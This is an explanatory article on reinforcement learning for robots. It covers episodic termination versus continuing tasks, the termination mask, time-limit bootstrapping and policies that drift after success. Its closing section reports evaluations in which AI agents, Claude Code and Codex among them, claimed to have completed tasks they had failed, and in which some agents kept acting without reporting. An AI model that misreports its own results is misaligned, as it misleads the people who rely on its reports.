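# Episodic termination versus continuing tasks in reinforcement learning for embodied control

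## What are episodic and continuing tasks, and how does reaching a goal differ from holding it?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Robots do much of this practice in short attempts, in which the robot starts from a standard position, tries to reach a goal, and then returns to the start to try again. Many training set-ups end the attempt as soon as the robot reaches the goal. This is harmless if the robot only has to reach the goal, but may not be if it also has to stay there.

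Suppose a robot arm has to bring its fingertip to a marked point in the air, and it gets there after a second or two. The programmer can then stop the trial, put the arm back and start again, or leave the arm running and keep scoring it, so that drifting off the point lowers its score. People would describe both versions as "reach the target", but the arm has to learn different things in each.

### State, action, reward, return

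Reinforcement learning splits the world into an agent and its environment, which exchange signals in discrete time steps. The state describes the situation at one step, which for the arm means its joint angles, its joint velocities and the target's position. The action is what the agent does next, perhaps applying a set of motor torques. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes.

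A simple reward for the arm would be 1 on every step when the fingertip is within a centimetre of the target, and 0 otherwise. This reward uses a success predicate, which checks at each step whether the goal condition holds.

The agent's aim is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, and not just the next reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, writes the discounted return from step t as

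Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of a reward with each further step into the future. The sum can be rewritten as Gₜ = rₜ + γ Gₜ₊₁, the current reward plus the discounted return from the next step. The value of a state is the average return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. This recursive form lets an algorithm estimate the value of one state from its own estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping.

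Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction has no end, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favors reaching rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 has a discounted value of 0.86 if the agent gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Murphy also notes that the agent behaves as if each step had a 1 − γ chance of being the last. With γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, the interaction would last about two seconds on average, which is short for an arm that has to hold a position. At that setting, a reward one minute away has less than a trillionth of the weight of an immediate reward.

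### How an episode ends

An episode is one bounded stretch of interaction, after which a reset returns the environment to a starting state. A simulator can reset without extra work, but in a laboratory a person or a script has to do it, and the person may have to pick up a block that fell on the floor. Where a new episode starts does not depend on how the last one ended. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) describes the agent as "teleported" to a start state, which is roughly how a reset appears to the agent.

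Termination is the end of an episode at a state that the designer treats as final, with all later reward counted as zero. A Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards, never stops, so designers usually represent termination with an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves once it enters. *Robot Learning Weekly Exercise 6* (Toussaint and Hönig, 2024), a problem sheet for students at the Technical University of Berlin, calls this state "Nirvana". Every action in the terminal state leads to Nirvana, no action leads out, and there is no reward inside. The infinite sum of rewards then equals the episode's finite sum, because every extra term is zero.

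In the arm's case, this ending is a fiction. The return includes no rewards after the fingertip touches the point, but the real arm is still there and still has weight.

White shows that the extra state is unnecessary, using a chain of three states in which each step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends when the agent moves right from the third. White sends that last move back to the first state instead of adding a fourth, and lets the discount factor vary from one transition to another. Each future reward is then multiplied by all the discounts on the way to it, so a discount of zero on the transition that ends the episode removes every later reward from the sum. The return is the same as before, with no change to the states or the physics.

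So termination belongs to the objective that a designer lays over the environment. A designer could change that zero back to 0.99 and the robot's mechanics would be exactly what they were. (The same zero also enters the update by which the agent learns its values.)

Truncation means cutting an episode off for an outside reason, most often a time limit, although the task itself has not ended. It can look identical to termination from outside, but the return should be calculated differently. Toussaint and Hönig point out that a truncated policy could have collected more reward. If the last state gave reward r and the policy "could just rest there", it would be fair to add r/(1 − γ), the discounted value of receiving r on every step forever. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99 this adds 100, which can be far more than the arm collected before the cutoff. They note that Gym environments, simulated tasks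 with a widely used common interface, report truncation and termination separately for this reason, but that in practice people usually ignore the difference and report the truncated sum.

### Tasks with no last step

A continuing task has no final step, and all future rewards count. Murphy, who calls it a "continual task", replaces the sum of rewards with the average reward per step. White keeps a discounted sum, with a constant discount factor γ below 1.

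The same physical problem can often be either an episodic or a continuing task. A standard example is a cart that moves along a track to balance a hinged pole. In the episodic version, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, and then the task resets. In the continuing version, it gets 0 on ordinary steps and −1 for each fall, with discounting. The best policy in both versions keeps the pole up for as long as possible. The episodic version ends at failure, so an agent that does badly loses future reward. By contrast, if an arm's episode ends when it reaches its goal, termination occurs in the state the agent should seek.

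Whether a task ends at the goal can change which behaviour is best. Toussaint and Hönig compare a terminal goal with a "tunnel goal", where the agent collects its reward, goes straight back to a starting state and carries on. Suppose the agent can take either a short route of one transition to a reward a, or a long route of five transitions to a larger reward b. If the goals are terminal, the returns are γa and γ⁵b. If they are tunnels, the agent repeats its chosen route forever, and the returns are γa/(1 − γ²) and γ⁵b/(1 − γ⁶). With γ = 0.9, a = 1 and b = 2, the long route gives the higher return when the goals are terminal (1.18 against 0.90), but the short route does when they are tunnels (4.74 against 2.52), because the agent completes it three times as often.

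The tunnel is a continuing task, but the agent in it never stays at the goal. A task can be continuing without requiring the agent to hold a goal. Whether the agent must hold it depends on what the goal is. The distinction between reaching and holding a goal is separate from the one between episodic and continuing tasks, and it has its own history.

### Achievement and maintenance

An agent satisfies an achievement goal by making a condition true once. A maintenance goal requires the agent to keep a condition true over time.

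The distinction goes back at least to the late 1980s and to work on programming mobile robots at SRI International, a research institute. In classical planning, a goal was a state of the world, and the program searched for a sequence of actions that would produce it. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) instead gave SRI's robot Flakey goals that were conditions on a whole stretch of time. In their notation, (!p) is true of a stretch if p holds in its last state, and (#p) is true if p holds throughout.

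A year later, Kaelbling (1988) used the now familiar names in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*. For "goals of achievement", written ach(p), the agent should make p true as soon as possible. For goals of "maintenance", written maint(p), the agent should keep p true for as long as it can, if p is already true. The two are dual, in that the negation of achieving p is maintaining not-p.

Achievement and maintenance goals place very different demands on a single action. For an achievement goal, Kaelbling requires only that the action be consistent with p eventually being true. Kaelbling concedes that this may seem too weak, but sees no good way to define "progress" that would work in every domain. The maintenance test is stricter because, if p is true now, the action must guarantee that p is true at the next instant.

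In one of Kaelbling's examples, a robot needs both a hammer and a saw, which may be in different rooms. The robot fetches the nearer tool first. If that is the hammer, its goal then changes from ach to maint while the robot goes after the saw. Without that change, the specification would allow the robot to drop the hammer on the way.

Linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing endless sequences of states, makes these differences exact. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) uses it to define goals for software agents. Let g be the success predicate. F g ("eventually g") is true at a given step if g holds at that step or some later one. G g ("always g") is true if g holds at that step and every later one. Nesting the F and G operators gives a third form.

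| Form | In words | What it asks of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| F g | reach once | The fingertip is on the target at one step or more; anything may happen afterwards |
| G g | always keep | The fingertip is on the target from the first step and never leaves |
| F G g | reach, then keep for ever | From some step onwards the fingertip is on the target and never leaves again |

The order of the operators matters. G F g means that the arm always eventually returns to the target, so a fingertip that repeatedly tapped the point and withdrew would satisfy it without ever coming to rest.

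Dastani and colleagues build the compound goal from simpler parts. Their agent first adopts the goal of achieving the condition and, once it believes the condition is true, replaces that goal with the goal of maintaining it. In their example, a personal assistant program books a meeting. It has to put the meeting in everybody's calendar and then, because calendars change, make sure the participants remain available until the meeting takes place. Maintaining a condition until some event suits many robot tasks better than maintaining it for ever. A robot handing somebody a cup, for example, should hold it until the person has taken it, and then let go.

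A single arrival proves F g, and a single lapse refutes G g, but no finite trial can prove or refute F G g, which requires g to hold for ever from some point on. A fingertip that has stayed put for an hour may slip in the next minute, and one that has just slipped may return for good. Experimenters can instead set a dwell time, the number of consecutive steps for which the success predicate must hold before they count a success. With a dwell time of one step, this criterion is the same as F g.

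Another objection to defining maintenance as F G g is that it makes no allowance for interference. Saribatur, drawing on earlier work by Chitta Baral and colleagues, notes that an adversarial environment could prevent the agent from ever satisfying the goal. If someone nudges the arm once a minute, the arm fails F G g no matter how quickly it recovers. A weaker requirement is that the agent restore the condition, and keep it, whenever the interference stops for long enough. This seems more sensible for robots that work near people, though the designer must specify how long is long enough.

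### Goals that persist unaided

How much the difference between reaching a goal and holding it matters depends on what physically happens if the robot does nothing after making the success predicate true. A closed door usually stays closed, and a block on a table stays on the table, because friction, gravity and the latch keep them in place. In these cases, a robot that achieves F g also achieves F G g, unless something disturbs the scene.

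Other goals need continued control. A balanced pole starts to topple as soon as the corrections stop. An object in a robot's hand falls when the fingers relax, and an outstretched arm sags under its own weight unless its motors hold it up. Here a policy can satisfy F g and still fail F G g, because the actions that brought the robot to the goal may not keep it there.

The distinction between reaching a goal and holding it is less clear than these examples suggest, because small details can change which one a task requires. A door with a spring closer stays shut by itself, but somebody has to hold it open. A block at the very edge of a table or on top of a shaky tower is hard to classify because it may fall. For the arm, much depends on the software between the policy and the motors. If the policy outputs joint positions and a conventional controller drives the joints to them, repeating the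 last command will more or less hold the arm still. If the policy outputs raw torques, it has to supply the right ones at every step, or the fingertip drops.

A trained policy keeps acting after it reaches the goal. It produces an action at every step until it is switched off, including in states it never encountered in training. A block left alone on a table would stay there, but the gripper that placed it can knock it away. The block will stay in place only if the policy has learned to leave it alone or another program switches the policy off.

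## Why can ending an episode at success leave an agent unable to hold the goal?

A policy learns to leave a placed block alone only if its training depends on what it does after placing the block. When success ends the episode, training doesn't depend on those later actions, because the formula most reinforcement learning algorithms use to learn values multiplies the next state's estimated value by zero at termination.

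### The termination mask

After every step, a bootstrapping algorithm has a state s, a reward r and a next state s′. It combines them into a target y, and then moves its estimate of the value of s a little way towards y. The target is

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

where V(s′) is the current estimate for the next state, and d is 1 if the episode terminates on arrival in s′ and 0 if it does not. On an ordinary step, the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. On a terminating step the factor 1 − d, known as the termination mask, is zero, and only r remains.

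Suppose an arm earns a reward of 1 for every step its fingertip is at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the next state is worth about 100 if the arm arrives gently and can stay, but might be worth 60 if it arrives at full speed and swings past. If the episode ends at success, the termination mask multiplies both values by zero, so both arrivals get the same value target.

Value estimates for earlier states bootstrap from those for later states, so the omission spreads back through the whole episode. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on learning agile driving without resets, derives that when episodes terminate at a collision, the learned value estimates the return only up to the first collision. If the mask applies at success instead, the value covers only the return up to the first success.

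Textbooks treat the mask as essential. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists bootstrapping across a terminal state as the most common one-line mistake in computing returns, because the value function then learns "fake continuation values" for a future that does not exist. It includes a short test that the learning target on every terminal transition equals the immediate reward. This is sound advice for a board game, where nothing happens after the last move. But an arm still exists after it touches its target, so its continuation value is real, and a program can pass the test while ignoring every consequence of reaching the target badly.

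### A point mass that overshoots

A point mass moving on a line is a simple example of this effect that can be checked by hand. Its position x and velocity v are integers. On each step the agent changes v by −1, 0 or +1, and the mass then moves by the new v. It starts at rest at x = −6, and the goal is x = 0.

Two policies both move at speed 1 in the first step and speed 2 in the second. The fast policy then speeds up to 3 and reaches the goal at step 3. The careful policy stays at speed 2 for step 3, then slows to 1 and reaches the goal at step 4, and is at rest there from step 5.

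| Step | Fast: v | Fast: x | Careful: v | Careful: x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| 1 | 1 | −5 | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | **0** | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | **0** |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | **0** |
| 7 | −1 | 2 | 0 | **0** |
| 8 | −1 | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| 9 | −1 | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| 10 | 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** |

From step 4 on, the fast columns show the best possible recovery. The mass needs three steps to lose its speed, and by then it is at x = 3 and has to come back. It could cross the goal at step 8 by returning at speed 2, but it would overshoot again. It can stay at the goal from step 9 at the earliest.

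Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends as soon as x = 0. The fast policy scores −3 and the careful one −4. No policy can reach x = 0 in fewer than three steps, so the fast policy is optimal. With a better algorithm or longer training, the agent would only learn it more reliably.

The two policies diverge at x = −3 with v = 2, where the agent can speed up or coast. Suppose that a step earns a reward of −1 if it begins away from the goal and 0 otherwise. Both policies keep the same scores, since every step up to the first arrival begins away from the goal, but later steps that begin away from the goal are now penalized too. From x = 0 with v = 3, five later steps begin away from the goal even with the best recovery, so the value of that state is −5. From x = 0 with v = 1, the mass can stop where it is, so the value is 0. Without discounting or a mask, speeding up is therefore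 worth −1 − 5 = −6 and coasting is worth −2. The mask removes the −5, so speeding up is worth −1 and becomes better than coasting, which is still worth −2.

| When the episode ends | Fast policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| At x = 0, at any speed | −3 | −4 |
| At x = 0 with v = 0, each step costing 1 | −10 | −5 |
| Never, with a cost of 1 for each step that begins away from the goal | −8 | −4 |

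If termination also requires v = 0, the ranking reverses, because the fast policy must brake and return to the goal before the episode ends. Designers of docking tasks add velocity and dwell-time conditions for much the same reason.

### Indifference, missing data and extrapolation

When an episode ends at success, what happens afterward doesn't affect the objective, and the reset keeps it out of the training data. The policy network then has to extrapolate if it keeps running past the goal. These are separate problems that usually occur together, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

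The indifference comes from the objective alone. In the example, a policy that brakes after step 3 and a policy that accelerates forever both score −3, and their scores would still be equal with more data or a larger network.

*CaPtain* (2026) gives an example of behaviour drifting where the learned values are flat. It trains an agent that operates a robot through a series of requests and should call a finish function once the task is done. The critic, the network that estimates values, assigned about 1 to every state after success, so the decision to stop received no credit. Late in training, success as judged by the host program held at about 65%, while success by a stricter standard fell from about 60% to 44%. In the episodes that accounted for the drop, the agent had completed the task but kept measuring and comparing until it ran out of requests. Since these episodes continued after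 success, the agent had plenty of experience in those states. A small penalty per request and a lower reward for a missed finish still favoured stopping, which may be why the decline was gradual.

Because the reset comes immediately after success, the data contain transitions that end at the goal but none that start there. *Dueling World Models* (2026) isolates this problem in a maze of four rooms, where a program learns a model of the maze and plans with it. Among 200,000 transitions from episodes that terminated at the goal, none started there. The trained model's error was about 0.005 cells for every other cell, but 10.5 cells for the goal. No imagined route could end at the goal, so the agent could not even reach it. Planning succeeded 0% of the time, although all the standard measures of the model's accuracy looked excellent. When the policy that gathered the data could walk through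 the goal and carry on, planning success rose to 100% in every run.

If the policy keeps running after the point where its training episodes ended, it has to extrapolate. The fast policy chose +1 in all three of its training steps, so the simplest rule that fits its experience is "always speed up". A mass that follows this rule is at x = 49 by step 10, moving at speed 10. The recovery in the table above favours the fast policy because it assumes perfect braking, which the agent never practised.

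Adding the velocity condition makes arrival speed matter, but the data still contain no step that begins at rest on the goal. Holding the mass there requires the action 0. The careful policy's last two actions were both −1, and a network that kept outputting −1 would push the mass back the way it came.

Some researchers see leaving out the steps after success as a convenience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Feedback* (2020) describes a pirate who moves left or right along a line to reach a treasure box. It compares teaching the pirate to stay at the box to memorising material that won't be in the exam, which isn't wrong but may slow learning. That is reasonable if the task ends when the pirate finds the treasure, but an arm that has to hold its position must also learn to stay there.

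A designer can also end the objective while continuing to collect data. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), breaking a safety constraint reduces the weight of all later rewards, but the simulator keeps running. If a designer treated success this way in the point-mass task, the agent could learn to brake and return after reaching x = 0 with v = 3. It would still speed up at x = −3, because the reduced weights would mask the consequences.

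### A discount of zero and a goal that keeps itself

An absorbing state gives the same returns as the mask and makes the underlying assumption easier to see. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly for classical planning, where the planner has a special termination action at the goal. After that action, the state remains the goal state on every later step, at zero cost.

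Ending an episode at success treats the goal as if it would stay achieved forever without further control. This is harmless as bookkeeping, but as a description of a robot it is roughly true for a latched door and false for a balanced pole. In the point-mass task, it freezes the mass at x = 0 with a velocity of 3, when a mass moving at that velocity would leave x = 0 on the next step.

White's transition-based discounting makes the claim explicit as a discount of zero on the transition that ends the episode, so a designer can see it and change it. If the designer changed the zero on arrival to a 1, the first score in the example would fall from −3 to −8 and the second would stay at −4.

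The discount at termination can also take intermediate values. White calls a discount of zero "hard termination" and a small positive discount "soft termination", and compares them on a taxi that has to pick up a passenger on a small grid and drive to a destination. Each move carries a penalty of 1, plus a small extra penalty for turning that doubles with a passenger aboard. With hard termination at the pickup, the taxi takes the route with the fewest turns to the passenger, but then faces the wrong way for the second leg, and the whole trip scores −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup, the later penalties slightly affect the earlier decisions, so the taxi approaches from a better direction and scores −7.7.

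The right amount of softness depends on the task. For the point mass, a discount of 0.1 on arrival would be too small, because the fast policy would score −3 − 0.1 × 5 = −3.5, still better than the careful policy's −4. With a discount of 0.5, the fast policy would score −5.5, and the careful policy would win.

White also shows why the zero discount should apply to a transition rather than a state. If it applies to the state of being at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, the taxi collects the passenger, drives off one square, comes back, and repeats this indefinitely. Each return to the pickup point cuts off the negative rewards still to come, so going back looks better than completing the trip.

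### When an agent avoids finishing

The point mass rushes into its goal because every step gives a negative reward. If the step rewards are positive instead, ending the episode at the goal can lead the agent to stay just outside it for as long as possible.

Many designers guide a robot with a dense reward, one that it receives on every step and that grows as it gets closer to the goal. Suppose this reward is 0.9 per step just outside the goal, γ is 0.99, and entering the goal terminates the episode with a one-off bonus B. Hovering outside for ever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. Hovering for k steps and then entering is worth

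90 + γᵏ(B − 90)

If B is below 90, the second term is a loss that shrinks with each step of delay, so the agent's best policy is never to finish. If B is above 90, it should enter at once. A bonus of 10 is therefore far too small, even though it is more than ten times the reward of 0.9. The threshold rises with the discount factor, from 9 at γ = 0.9 to 900 at γ = 0.999, so a designer who raises γ to make the agent more far-sighted can accidentally bring the problem back.

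In this situation, the rewards stop only at the goal. If the episode continued after the agent reached the goal, and each step there gave a reward of 1, staying would be worth 100, so the agent would enter the goal and stay.

*SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan et al., 2026), a study of spacecraft docking, proves the general result that an agent can earn more by hovering outside the goal than by entering it. This is true for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1 if hovering gives a positive reward R per step and the goal is absorbing and gives no reward. Hovering forever is then worth R/(1 − γ), which is more than any policy can earn by entering the goal after a finite number of steps.

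Arora and colleagues show in experiments that partial termination can be enough to keep an agent from holding the goal. They start from an existing method that multiplies all future reward by a number below 1 whenever the robot breaks a safety rule, for instance by approaching the dock too fast. With γ = 0.99, a termination probability of 0.3 per step at the goal reduces the value of staying there to 2.3% of what it would be without termination. In simulations of a platform floating on air bearings, agents trained with this method complied with the safety rules 99.4% of the time. They entered the docking zone in 53.8% of episodes but spent only 1.4% of their time in it, and never completed a docking. Arora and colleagues then added a second critic, which counts every step within the docking tolerances and ignores the safety terminations. With this critic, the agent docked in 90.6% of episodes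 and complied with the safety rules 98.8% of the time.

The problem also occurs when the agent learns its reward from examples. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that pass as the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one popular form of this reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. Here D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action came from the expert. The absorbing state after the goal implicitly gets zero reward, so the agent gains by delaying the end of the episode.

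One worked example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator would give a reward of about 0.30 for the step from 1 to 2, 0.48 for the step into the goal, and almost nothing for the step back, which the expert never takes. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is about 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the loop. The expert's route would score higher only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2% of the reward for the last, and here it is 63%.

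In simulated tasks where a Kuka robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another, this reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues solved the tasks by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the absorbing state, so that ending the episode could earn reward if the expert did it. They also tested Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. With no demonstrations and an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, Hopper reached about a third of the expert's score, because a constant positive reward adds up for as long as the robot stays upright.

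Similar behaviour has appeared in robotics work with hand-designed rewards. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot stood still while facing its target because the reward for facing the right way was positive on every step. *Dejavu* (2025) warns that a robot whose reward depends on how closely its view matches a stored image can find a similar pose and start "vibrating in place". To prevent this, *Dejavu* rewards progress and penalises idling.

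The sign of the reward affects how an agent values failures as well as goals. Kobayashi (2023) argues in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State…* that a value of zero after termination is neutral only if rewards average about zero. If rewards are mostly positive, zero is less than the agent could have earned by continuing, so training undervalues every ending, including success. Mostly negative rewards have the opposite effect, so training overvalues every ending, including failure.

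Kobayashi tested this by shifting every reward up or down by a constant. Such a shift can change which policy is best when episodes terminate, but not when a task never ends, because it then changes every policy's value by the same amount. On a task of balancing two linked poles, an algorithm based on the widely used soft actor-critic (SAC) scored 8,662 with positive rewards and the usual mask, but only 36 after Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward. On a reaching task, the mask gave a worse score with positive rewards (−15.2) than with negative ones (−6.3). Those simulations also counted time limits as terminations.

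In a hardware test, a robot made of a chain of five motorised joints hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. The reward was always negative, and an episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. With the usual mask, the robot learned to trip the current limit as quickly as possible.

Negative rewards do not guarantee that an agent will reach the goal, though. Georgiev and colleagues describe a line of states from 0 to 5, with the goal at 5, where each step from state x gives a reward of −(x + 1). Without discounting, walking from 0 to the goal gives a total of −15, while staying at 0 gives −1 per step forever, so its total falls without limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying gives −10 and walking about −11.4, so the best policy is to stay at 0. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying gives −20 and walking about −13.1, so the best policy is to walk to the goal.

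### Time limits mistaken for endings

When a simulator stops an episode after 1,000 steps, a walking robot may still be upright and able to earn more reward. If the program sets d = 1 at that point, the target omits V(s′), just as it does at success. The same state then has a target of r when time runs out there and r + γV(s′) at other times, so its learned value settles somewhere between the two.

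In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) recommend setting d = 1 only when the task itself ends. At a timeout the simulator still resets, but the target keeps the term γV(s′), which estimates the rewards the robot would have collected if the episode had continued. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

One simple test uses a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, where each move subtracts 1 from the reward and episodes last at most three steps. An agent that treats timeouts as terminations always heads for the nearer goal. An agent that bootstraps at timeouts learns to go for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy when time is unlimited, even though it never experiences an episode longer than three steps.

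In simulated robotics, agents trained with the correction clearly outperformed standard ones. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and a two-legged walker in episodes of 300 steps, then let the policies run for up to a million. One corrected Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a target that moved after each success. Success did not end the episode, so the agent had to continue from whatever position its last success had left it in. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and the tests lasted 1,000. The corrected agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

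Bootstrapping at timeouts also helped with experience replay, in which an algorithm stores old transitions and learns from them repeatedly. An earlier study had found that large stores badly slowed learning on a grid task with a 200-step limit. Pardo and colleagues reproduced that result, then found that the size of the store hardly mattered once they bootstrapped at timeouts. They attribute the slowdown to timeouts falling in different states as the agent's behaviour changes, so that old transitions record endings that no longer apply.

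Sometimes a time limit is part of the task, as in a race. In that case, Pardo and colleagues give the agent the remaining time as an input and keep the mask. Hopper, which had 300 steps to travel as far as it could, learned to throw itself forward just before the end, a move they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Like the fast point mass, it scored better at termination by moving in a way that would have hurt its performance afterward.

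Later work supports the correction. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that bootstrapping at time limits improved results significantly, especially on two simulated walkers that often last until the limit, and noted that papers often don't document whether they do this. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes the successor to the Gym interface, illustrates the difference with a race. An agent whose episodes terminate after a fixed number of laps should optimise for exactly that number, while an agent whose episodes are truncated there should drive as if the race continued. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* (2026) describes masking true terminals and bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

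Two papers account for the missing rewards in other ways. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) runs episodes past their nominal limit until the discounted rewards still missing are too small to matter. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, 459 extra steps bring the possible error below 1. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) scores recorded robot episodes. It counts a timed-out episode as a failure only if that episode neither reaches a goal nor overlaps with one that does.

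None of this helps an agent whose episodes end at success, because the program flags success as a true terminal and standard practice does not bootstrap from true terminals. A programmer could flag success as a truncation instead. Pardo and colleagues argue that bootstrapping is appropriate whenever an episode ends early for a reason that is not part of the task, and a task of holding a position does not end on arrival. In the point-mass example, the target for speeding up would then include the missing −5, provided that the network's estimate of the value of x = 0 with v = 3 was correct.

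Bootstrapping through the termination, as is done for time limits, probably would not solve this. An agent has usually passed through the state where the clock runs out in the middle of other episodes, so training can correct that state's value. If every episode resets at the goal, no transition begins there, and training never corrects the estimate V(s′). Kobayashi tried bootstrapping through every termination. On the pole-balancing task with positive rewards, the SAC-based algorithm scored slightly higher than with the termination mask (9,357 against 8,662), but the algorithm based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO) scored much lower (1,031 against 5,501). Those episodes ended in failure rather than success, but in either case the network had no experience of what came after the ending. To learn the consequences of arriving badly, an agent needs at least some training steps that begin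 after it has arrived.

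## What happens when trained policies keep running after success?

Some trained policies reach a goal and then drift away from it or undo it, and others finish one task in a position from which they cannot begin the next. One would expect these failures from agents that never practised past success. But most of the experiments that recorded them did not vary how training episodes end, so they cannot show that termination was the cause, and in the case with the best measurements termination was not the cause.

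### Goals that a policy reaches and then loses

That case is a simulated task in which two robot arms have to fit a peg into a hole. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, trained policies with soft actor-critic and scored success only at the last of 500 steps. In one version, four policies that had each learned the whole task took turns, switching on a timer about every 62 steps regardless of the robot's progress. In another, a single policy had control throughout and received as much training as the other four combined.

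The four policies often got the peg in but rarely kept it there. In one training run, they reached a successful position but lost it by the last step in 45.0% of episodes, and held it to the end in only 1.5%. Qin and colleagues define retention as, of the episodes that reach the goal, the fraction that still satisfy it at the last step. Averaged over four training runs, retention was 0.023 for the four policies and 0.734 for the single policy.

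To test whether the switching was responsible, Qin and colleagues used the same four trained policies but changed one rule, so that whichever policy was in control when the peg first went in stayed in control until the end. They ran 30 episodes per training run under each rule.

| Training run | Clock keeps switching: held, of those that reached the goal | No switching after success: held, of those that reached the goal |
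|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 14 | 5 of 9 |
| 2 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 13 |
| 3 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 4 | 0 of 27 | 15 of 25 |
| All | 4 of 58 | 32 of 56 |

Retention rose in all four runs. There is a one-in-eight chance that four runs would all move in the same direction by luck, and the two rules did not start from identical positions. Still, the effect is large, and the switching is very likely the main reason the robot lost the peg. The timed switch could put another policy in control after the task was solved, and that policy's way of solving the task could disturb the peg.

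Even without switching, the robot lost the peg in 24 of 56 episodes while the policy that had just inserted it was still in control. Termination at success cannot explain these losses, because the training episodes always ran for the full 500 steps. So a policy can train on episodes that continue past success and still be bad at holding the goal. More practice may help, since the single policy did better and had four times as much training as any one of the four policies.

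### Agents that finish the task and carry on

An agent can also leave the completed task intact but never stop. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose vision-language models 1,000 short tasks in simulated houses, such as turning on a lamp. At each step, the model received one first-person image and chose to move, look around, click on an object or file a report. It had to end the episode with a report on the state of the task, and it got no signal that an action had worked. They scored the final state of the house separately from the report.

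InternVL3.5-38B, an openly available model, met the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it used up its steps without reporting. Most of its actions after meeting the goal were navigation commands, so a typical agent turned on the lamp and then kept walking around the house. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the goal in 577 episodes and failed to report in only 4.

Many of the 399 episodes are very easy tasks. In 108 of them, the agent only had to look at an object and report whether it was, say, open or closed. In another 99, it had to click on an object already in view. The model clicked on the right object in all 99 but then reported correctly in only 20. The difficulty of acting in the house is unlikely to explain these failures.

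Chen and colleagues check the goal in the final state, so the lamp was still on at the end of any lamp episode among the 201. An agent that approached an object as instructed and then wandered off would not be among the 399. The count therefore includes only agents that carried on without undoing their own work.

When models reported correctly, they did so on average within about one or two steps of meeting the goal, so the agents that ran out of steps were probably not just slow. To test whether agents were wasting steps on blocked paths and objects out of reach, Chen and colleagues reran the tasks with an added signal for each problem. InternVL's blocked moves fell from 11.9 to 7.4 per episode, but its rate of correct completions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, and it ran out of steps without reporting about as often as before. For Qwen3.6-27B, the same signals raised correct completions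 by 12.1 points.

These results don't show that episodic termination caused the failure. Chen and colleagues tested existing models without training any, so they could not compare termination rules. The failure is at most consistent with a lack of practice after success. They also point out that requiring a report may bring out failures that a plain stop command would not.

Other models have the opposite problem. In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4 filed a report that contradicted the state of the house in 69.9% of episodes. *RUIBench* (2026), a study of the interfaces through which AI agents operate robots, found a similar problem in newer agents. Claude Code claimed to have completed the task at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A fresh judge, shown the final images, could detect 70.2% of Claude Code's failures. Deciding when to stop is evidently a separate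 skill from doing the task, and agents can stop too early or too late.

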